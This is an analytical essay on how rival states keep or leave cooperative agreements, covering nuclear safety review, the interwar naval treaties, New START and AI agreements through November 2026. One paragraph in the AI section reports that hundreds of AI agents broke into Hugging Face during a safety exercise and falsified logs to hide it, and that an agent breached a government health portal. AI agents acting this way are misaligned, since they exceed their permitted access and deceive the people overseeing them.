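Governments adopted a treaty on preventing accidents, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), five years after the operators had organised themselves. It could take effect only after 22 states had ratified it, including 17 that had operated a reactor, so states without reactors could not bring it into force by themselves. It took effect in October 1996 and applies to civil nuclear power stations on land. Members must have enough qualified staff, tested emergency plans and an effective regulator that is separate from any body promoting nuclear power, but the treaty contains few precise technical limits.

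Every three years or so, each member writes a report on how it meets these duties. Other members send written questions, then discuss the report in closed groups that mix states with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each group agrees by consensus on a list of challenges and suggestions for the country. The IAEA calls the treaty "an incentive instrument" in *Parties to Nuclear Safety Convention Complete Sixth Review Meeting*. The treaty has no inspectors, and a state that ignores the suggestions only faces the same questions at the next meeting.

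The *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety shows that most states with reactors take the process seriously. Members asked 5,481 written questions before the April 2026 meeting and left only 79 unanswered. Thirteen of the 98 members submitted no report, but none of them has a nuclear power station. India and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are also members, and a Pakistani official presided over the meeting. Iran, which has a power reactor, is not a member.

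A high response rate does not show that the replies were useful. The *Summary Report* (2023) of the previous meeting noted that some replies had no technical substance.

### The Swiss amendment

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a stricter convention that would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and limit the damage from any that occurred. The draft added that "these objectives shall also be applied at existing plants", according to PreventionWeb's *US, Europeans row over post Fukushima nuclear safety step*. The requirement for existing plants was more controversial because improving an old reactor can be very expensive.

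The United States lobbied against the amendment, and Swissinfo's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reports that Russia opposed it too. The rivals took the same side because both ran many old reactors. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* gives other reasons for opposing it. An American official argued that ratification would have distracted members from the more useful aim of full participation, and some diplomats thought a harsher treaty might deter states already reluctant to submit to review. Critics of the amendment added that American companies had already spent billions of dollars on safety since Fukushima.

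On 9 February 2015 the members unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted*, states should build new plants so that an accident would not require long-term protective measures outside the site, and improve existing plants to meet the same principles as far as possible. The declaration is not legally binding. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, said that Switzerland had not reached its goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide, but he called the result a success in his agency's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*.

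Both judgements are defensible. The declaration kept much of the Swiss text but lost its legal force. The original draft had called only for "appropriate" improvements at old plants, which would have left governments considerable discretion. By 2023, all but one of the members with power stations covered the declaration's principles in their national reports, and the exception explained its position at the meeting. The non-binding promise had become a normal subject of review, though that is weaker evidence of a lasting norm than money spent on old reactors.

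The conference could have adopted the amendment by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could have vetoed it, but it would have bound only the states that ratified it. The United States and Russia had about 30 per cent of the world's power reactors, so a stricter rule without them would have missed many of the plants it was meant to improve. The European Union had already written a similar, binding objective into its law in 2014. States that wanted a stricter rule could therefore have one among themselves, while the wider treaty kept a standard that the United States and Russia would accept.

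### Zaporizhzhia

In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. The Convention on Nuclear Safety makes each state responsible for the plants on its territory and has no procedure for dealing with a member that captures another member's reactors. The IAEA's board voted 26 to 2 that month to condemn Russia's actions, with Russia and China against, but it could not make Russia leave.

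Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, set out seven pillars of nuclear safety in wartime, drawn from the agency's existing standards. The pillars have no legal force of their own. In 2023 he added five principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, including that no one should attack it, launch attacks from it, or use it as a base for heavy weapons or troops. IAEA staff have been at the site since 1 September 2022 and have reported military vehicles in its turbine halls and frequent explosions nearby.

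| Pillar | Record at Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|
| Intact reactors and fuel stores | Drones have struck the site, but no serious release of radiation has followed |
| Working safety equipment | Emergency generators have started when needed, but maintenance has suffered |
| Staff able to work without undue pressure | Broken: the plant is under military occupation, and drone strikes have killed workers |
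| Secure power from the grid | Broken: 28 complete losses by November 2026 |
| Uninterrupted supplies | Broken: no diesel delivery reported between March and December 2026 |
| Radiation monitoring and emergency plans | Monitoring continues, but war makes an evacuation harder |
| Reliable contact with the regulator | Broken: Ukraine's regulator has no access to the plant |

The Zaporizhzhia plant's reactors are shut down but still need electricity to cool their fuel. Before the war the plant could draw on ten power lines, according to the IAEA's *Update 343*. The IAEA's *Update 348* (2026) records a fifteenth complete loss of outside power on 26 April 2026. The plant had thirteen more in the next seven months, the latest beginning on 25 November. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) describes how staff saved diesel for the backup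 generators by turning off the heating and running some cooling pumps only part of the time.

The IAEA has had more success with repairs. On 5 December, the ninth local ceasefire it had negotiated allowed crews to repair the line (Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026)). The plant's Russian managers said that power returned that evening (New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026)).

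Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of endangering the Zaporizhzhia plant. The IAEA usually describes damage without saying who caused it, as it did after drone strikes killed workers there on 30 October and 9 November (The Kyiv Independent's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*). This restraint probably helps the agency keep its staff at the site and negotiate with both armies, but it also makes penalising whoever broke the principles harder for other states.

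### The dispute reaches the review meetings

Russia and Ukraine both attended the review meetings of 2023 and 2026. The 2023 summary, adopted by consensus, mentioned an "armed conflict" in Ukraine but did not name Russia or the occupied plant. In the *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023), published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), 41 members, including the United States, objected to these omissions, saying that every group had discussed the plant's seizure.

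In 2026 Russia went further by covering the Zaporizhzhia plant in its own national report and claiming that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction. The UK government replied in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and that accepting a report from a state that neither lawfully owned nor regulated it would damage the whole review process. EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a statement by most EU members and eleven other countries, lists ten articles of the treaty that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling. Hungary and the United States had signed the joint statement of 2023 but did not join this one.

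The members again agreed on a summary. It recorded that one member had lost control of a nuclear installation because of armed conflict, with a footnote that some members disagreed about the reporting on Zaporizhzhia. The EU members welcomed the wording, which was a little more specific than the 2023 text but still did not identify who had taken the plant. Technical work continued alongside the dispute. Ukraine sent 276 questions to other members, and Russia, South Korea and China gave the presentations at a session on regulating new technology.

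### Common danger or light duties?

Supporters of nuclear safety cooperation argue that it lasts because an accident anywhere harms every operator. The responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima support this argument. Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its own after Fukushima, although neither accident happened in the European Community or the EU. The argument also explains why Soviet and American operators joined the same association before the Cold War ended.

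The opposing view is that the agreements last because they require so little, like the shallow arms treaties that Downs and colleagues describe. Governments can usually meet their treaty duties by writing reports and answering questions, and when Switzerland proposed a more demanding duty, the largest nuclear states refused to make it binding. Peer review by WANO also demands more, since a plant has to show its faults to outsiders, but confidentiality makes this easier to accept.

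Zaporizhzhia suggests that both explanations are partly right. Two armies have stopped fighting around a power line nine times because they feared an accident, though no treaty required them to. But that fear has not led them to spare the line, and an army gives up little by agreeing to a ceasefire of a few days in a small area. Russia's attendance at review meetings does not show much commitment to safety either, because Russia used the latest one to support a territorial claim.

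The common danger also matters more to operators than to governments. An operator can lose its whole business after somebody else's accident, whereas a government at war may accept a small chance of disaster in order to hold a plant or cut off an enemy's electricity. That may be why the strongest cooperation developed among operators and concerned everyday practice. Because the treaties imposed only light duties, governments had little reason to leave, and Ukraine could still question Russia in front of the other members after four years of war.

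## How rivals leave: withdrawal, suspension and expiry

Limits on weapons demand much more of governments than the nuclear safety conventions do, and rivals have repeatedly escaped such limits.

| How a rival leaves | Example | Usual effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives notice of withdrawal | Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty, 1934 | The rival openly rejects the rule, but may obey it until the notice runs out |
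| Suspends its participation | Russia and New START, 2023 | The rival can claim to observe the main limits, but others can no longer check |
| Lets the agreement expire | The United States and Russia, 2026 | Nobody breaks a promise, so nobody has to justify anything |
| Stays and blocks decisions | Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement | The old rules still apply but go out of date |

### The 5:5:3 ratio

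After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships they could barely afford. They met in Washington in November 1921 with France and Italy, and signed a treaty in February 1922. Germany, which the peace settlement had already disarmed, and Soviet Russia took no part.

The Washington Naval Treaty set ceilings on the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese ceilings were in the ratio 5:5:3.

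Japan's naval experts had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 per cent, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the negotiators on their side knew how much Japan would concede. It was still a fairly good bargain for Japan. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan began the talks with a capital-ship fleet 55 per cent the size of America's but a national output only 18 per cent as large, and would probably have lost an arms race.

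Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States kept 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10. With a few exceptions, the three had to disable the rest within six months of the treaty taking effect and finish scrapping them within 18 months. Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a slide presentation, puts their total at more than 1.6 million tons, including ships still under construction. The parties also promised to start almost no new capital ships for ten years.

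Governments that cancel half-built ships do more than promise what they would have done anyway. But money was short in all three countries, and they might never have finished some of these ships. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that arms control usually reflects, rather than creates, a state's willingness to adjust its forces.

### Competition moves to cruisers

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) calls the lack of restrictions on ships below 10,000 tons the treaty's most notable gap. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard design. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because Britain and the United States, though not enemies, could not agree on cruisers.

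The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed the gap for the three largest navies. France and Italy did not accept these limits. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the figures, in tons:

| Class | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
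| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan thus got the share it wanted in most of the smaller classes. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which left Japan with about 72 per cent of the American tonnage in that class until 1936. These concessions did not satisfy the treaty's opponents in the Japanese navy, who accused the government of overruling the navy on a military question. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year.

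### Why Japan gave notice

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. By 1934 officers hostile to the naval treaties controlled its navy. Japan asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all refused. Its ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito, delivered Japan's notice on 29 December 1934. The accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for an end to the ratio system.

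Japan wanted the same upper limit for all three navies. According to *Japan to Act*, a contemporary newspaper report in Papers Past, Saito said that Japan would discard half its fleet if the others agreed. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), the American secretary of state replied that nations were entitled to equal security, but that their different defensive needs ruled out equal armaments. The United States had two oceans to defend and Britain a scattered empire, so equal totals would have made Japan the strongest power in East Asian waters. To the Japanese government, however, Hull's principle seemed to give Japan a permanently lower rank.

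Japan had accepted the unequal ratio for twelve years, so the ratio alone cannot explain its decision to end the treaty. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* notes that Japan gained important strategic benefits from the treaty, although its naval leaders did not see it that way. Mainly, Japan's ambitions in China had changed, making a clash with the United States more likely. The ratio gave the treaty's opponents a grievance that the public could easily understand. When the cabinet decided to end the treaty, naval chiefs joyfully sent the news by wireless to their squadrons, according to the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934).

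The limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, and Japan began building no new battleships before then. But it had secretly begun designing one in 1934, before it gave notice. Construction of the *Yamato* began in November 1937. The ship was about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes the American reaction to the notice as sluggish.

The United States, Britain and France tried to save part of the regime with a second London treaty in 1936, which limited the size and guns of ships but not total tonnage. Neither Japan nor Italy signed. Two years later, when Japan would not reveal what it was building, the three raised their limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Britain had also made a separate agreement in 1935 that allowed Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, and Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939.

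One part of the 1930 treaty had no expiry date. It required submarines to put the crew and passengers of a merchant ship in a place of safety before sinking it, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Germany accepted the rule in 1936 but abandoned it early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

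### New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011. It shows how a regime between rivals can weaken in stages, but it gives no evidence about outsiders because it had only two parties. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. They exchanged data twice a year, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. An inspector could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to hide their design.

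New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in August 2022, blaming Western sanctions. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but his government said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response. American officials judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, but they could not be sure.

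The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. *Nga*, a report that November by the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, says President Trump had not formally answered and talks on a replacement had not begun. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Russia's foreign minister said later that month that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but cannot show how many warheads each missile carries. Both countries could add warheads to existing missiles much faster than they could build new missiles. The limits may still influence both governments, but neither can show the other that it is complying.

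Other agreements with Russia ended less gradually. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile and complaining that China was free to build such weapons. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights. Russia followed in 2021, but the remaining members still use the treaty. In 2007 Russia suspended the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. It withdrew in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended the treaty too.

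### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump wants a new nuclear agreement that includes China. China held arms control talks with the United States in 2023 but suspended them the next year over American arms sales to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen, China. They repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration set no deadline or format for the talks and did not commit them to a new treaty, as Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out.

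Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Agreeing to discuss nuclear risks with both rivals is a modest change for China, which has long insisted that the other two make large cuts before it accepts limits. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

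Those talks would face much the same difficulty as the naval negotiations. AMAC's *Trump, Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions* gives January 2026 estimates of 5,420 warheads for Russia, 5,042 for the United States and 620 for China. A freeze would hold China to about an eighth of the American total, a far lower share than the one Japan rejected in 1934. Equal ceilings near the American level would let China expand eightfold. The remaining option is for the two larger powers to make deep cuts first, but they would have to trust China not to keep building.

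### What larger studies find

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traces 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. Deaths rose sharply around the world wars. Of the 47 that existed in 1914, 16 died during the First World War or within about a decade after it. These included both security organisations but only two of the 19 technical ones.

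Organisations with more members, and with members across the world, were less likely to cease to exist. This is weak evidence for admitting a rival, because a large membership may be partly a result of success and need not include a rival. When organisations did cease to exist, another body often took over their work, so their norms may have survived.

States withdraw from international organizations much less often than one would expect from the news. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave, and about half of the states that leave come back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a way to bargain for change. It is more likely when a state's preferences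 have moved away from other members' and when its power is declining. They find no consistent link between withdrawal and nationalism or populism.

Japan fits this account only partly. Its preferences had diverged, and it presented its notice as a step towards a fairer treaty. But its power was rising, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect rising states to wait for a stronger bargaining position. Japanese officers may have expected their position to worsen, because the US Congress had voted in March 1934 to build up to the treaty limits.

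Neither study isolates rivalry as a cause. Rivalry differs from diverging preferences, since two enemies may want the same rule about a particular weapon. Both studies also cover only organisations with at least three members and a secretariat, which excludes New START and the naval treaties. This exclusion matters because one departure can end an arms limit at once, though it seldom ends a large organisation.

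### The terms of exit

The 1930 naval treaty's "escalator" clause let a party exceed its limit if it felt threatened by an outsider's new ships, and the other two parties could then expand in proportion. If Britain had added 10 per cent to its destroyers, Japan could have added 10 per cent to its own smaller total. The clause therefore preserved the ratio that Japan objected to. Changing the ratio required everyone's consent, and neither Britain nor the United States wanted to give up its lead. The 1963 test ban avoided this problem by forbidding the same act to every party, so there were no shares to renegotiate as power shifted.

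An expiry date makes a limit easier to accept, because a government that regrets signing will not be bound for ever. Much depends on what happens if nobody acts. The Washington treaty would have continued after 1936 if no party had given notice, so Japan had to end it publicly and explain why. New START needed a new agreement to continue, so inaction was enough to end it.

Notice periods give the other members time to bargain or prepare. In most international organisations the period is six months to a year. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, obtained better terms, and cancelled its withdrawal before the period ended. The Washington treaty's two-year notice period suited battleships, which took several years to build. It would have been more useful if the other powers had started preparing at once and the treaty had required Japan to disclose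 its designs.

Japan faced few consequences at first for leaving the naval treaty. In a telegram at the time, the State Department observed that Japan had a legal right to give notice, and contrasted this with its violation of a separate treaty on China. The naval treaty also provided no benefits that the other members could withhold. Russia has stayed in the civil aviation regime, where its airlines could lose routes if it left. A rival's presence can also give a state a reason to belong. The United States rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 2023 partly because it did not want to leave China more influence there.

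The main penalty for leaving an arms limit is that the other side is free to build too. Katō accepted the ratio in 1922 because he thought Japan could not win an arms race. In July 1940 the US Congress voted to expand the American fleet by about 70 per cent, far more than Japan could match.

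## Which states have been admitted to AI agreements

No AI agreement yet binds the United States or China as firmly as the naval treaties bound Japan. Most are political declarations, which a government can abandon without notice. The two countries have signed some of these together, but each has also refused a text that the other accepted.

| Arrangement | Date | United States | China | Main promise |
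|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Identify and study shared risks |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Work towards thresholds for severe risk |
| Network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Founder | Not a member | Share research and test models jointly |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Declined | Signed | Make AI open, inclusive and safe |
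| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Cooperate voluntarily |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Not a member | Founder | Cooperate on AI and its governance |
| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | Party | Party | Communicate about AI incidents |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Allow some outside testing and share alerts |
| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | Founder | Not a member | Protect AI supply chains |

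### Four summits and the United Nations

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It invited China over the objections of some allies, but did not invite Russia. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The signatories promised to study the risks and develop policies to deal with them, but they did not promise to hold back any model, and the declaration set up no way to check what they did.

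On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain had put a stricter agreement among friendly governments inside a wider one that included China, much as Koremenos and colleagues describe in trade.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 kept this division. Ten countries and the European Union issued the leaders' declaration. Ministers from a larger group of countries promised to work towards common thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other companies in making separate commitments. Each company promised to set its own risk thresholds and not to develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below them.

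In San Francisco in November 2024, the United States and nine other members launched a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study and test advanced models. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a member and formed its own counterpart to the institutes a few months later. The network lets government scientists compare their methods, but it has no power over companies. The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025, after a change of government, but kept working with the others.

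China and the United States reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. China signed the final statement with about 60 other signatories, while the United States and Britain declined. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned other governments against heavy regulation and partnerships with authoritarian states.

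A year later, both rivals and more than 80 other countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was entirely voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The two summit texts that both rivals accepted, in 2023 and 2026, committed countries to very little, as Downs and colleagues would predict. But the Paris statement, which the United States did not endorse, was not noticeably stricter, so the presence of both rivals cannot be the only reason these texts are weak.

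The United Nations is the only forum that includes every state in the table. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy, and neither body covers military AI. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, although two of the experts were American. It objected to the UN having a role in governing AI, not to China's participation.

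### Separate groups in 2026

China first proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, but no country formally announced that it would join until 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Britain had kept Russia out of the Bletchley summit. Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union took part in founding the new organization.

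Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no limit on what members may build or release. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, which gave the new body some standing. The membership seems partly to fit the pattern Davis describes, in which states join with their friends. But Brazil and Indonesia also signed, and both have close dealings with the West, so political alignment with Beijing does not fully explain who joined.

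The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. The Emirates and the Netherlands attended Pax Silica's first summit but did not sign its founding declaration, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days.

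The full declaration, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mainly defines what the members want to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, materials and knowledge that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes the ports, power supplies and data networks on which AI supply chains depend. Members support cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government with its own rules. They also plan working groups and propose five subjects for them, ranging from adopting AI in key industries to the security of AI systems.

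The San Francisco Declaration has no common control list, no means of checking and no terms for leaving. This makes it looser than the Wassenaar Arrangement, which at least has lists, and far looser than COCOM, whose members could veto each other's sales. It covers who may obtain the ingredients of advanced AI, but not how safely members should build it. Its vocabulary is also unsettled. The text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, which according to a footnote just means artificial intelligence for some participants.

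The declaration does not name China, and when the US government launched Pax Silica, it said the initiative was not meant to isolate any one country. China evidently disagreed. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, objected to dividing countries along ideological lines and to closed, exclusive groupings.

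France sponsored a third group, which neither rival's government joined. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). So did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

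American companies can therefore accept a norm that their government has not endorsed, much as reactor operators formed WANO before governments had a treaty on preventing accidents. The Paris Call is weaker than WANO, however, because WANO sends reviewers into its members' plants, while a company can easily refuse a test under the Paris Call by citing the words "where appropriate".

### A channel for AI incidents

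The American and Chinese governments have conducted most of their direct talks on AI outside these groups. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round in the United States in September.

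At the talks, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, the White House announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange due by November (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the statement as light on details. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use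 the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement still used "artificial intelligence".

Neither government's announcement defined an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion using AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would be at each end of the line. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents also left its threshold vague, but it listed the facilities it covered and the information a state had to supply.

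Such a channel might help governments handle accidents involving AI agents, like two recent ones. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argues that if one rival's agents got into the other's sensitive systems, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

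Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for passing reports to each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. Without mandatory company reporting, a government could keep its promise and still send no warning, because it might not know an incident had happened.

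Some of the most specific public proposals have come from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed shared grades of risk and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail. It also proposed rules for dealing with a failure to report, an area where the 1986 nuclear convention is weak. The commentary isn't binding, but it suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese government want more than a point of contact.

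The channel was still not operating in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, VOA reports. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is uncertain whether that round took place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary published on 24 November, Abiri (2026) urged the two sides to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system.

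### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their nuclear talks with President Putin. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the promise.

In remarks quoted by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described the agreement as covering first "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". The first phrase would cover the choice of a single target, but the second might cover only the start of an operation, leaving machines to fight it. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had urged Trump to work with China to keep AI "under human control",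 which fits Bessent's account but is much more general.

The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower but firmer, because it dealt with one identifiable decision and the White House put it in writing. As recently as February 2026, both rivals had also declined to join the 35 of 85 countries at a conference in Spain that endorsed a written declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons.

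TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be hard in any case, since an attack ordered by a person may look the same from outside as one ordered by a machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations, leaving humans only to approve them.

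An unwritten promise needs no exit clause. Either leader could say later that he had meant something else.

### The argument over admitting China

Sunak argued for inviting China in 2023 because rules for AI would achieve little if one of its main developers stayed outside them. Bessent's case in 2026 is narrower. He said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he also expected an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The OpenAI break-ins are good evidence for his case. An American company caused them by accident, and one of them affected an American ally, so a group made up only of friendly states would still need warnings about such accidents and would have no way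 to send them to Beijing.

Chinese officials put more weight on status. At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, said that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. Mao's objection to exclusive groupings and the call in Yuyuan Tantian for China's full participation reflect the same concern. The argument has some force, because the naval ratio and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of members caused so much trouble. It also serves China's interest in gaining access to technology that the United States withholds.

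The first objection to inviting China was that it might not comply. Before the Bletchley summit, the former British prime minister Liz Truss urged Sunak to withdraw China's invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep to the summit's agreements. In 2024, China suspended its nuclear talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan, which gave such critics one piece of evidence. China could also suspend a channel for AI incidents, which would be needed most during that kind of dispute.

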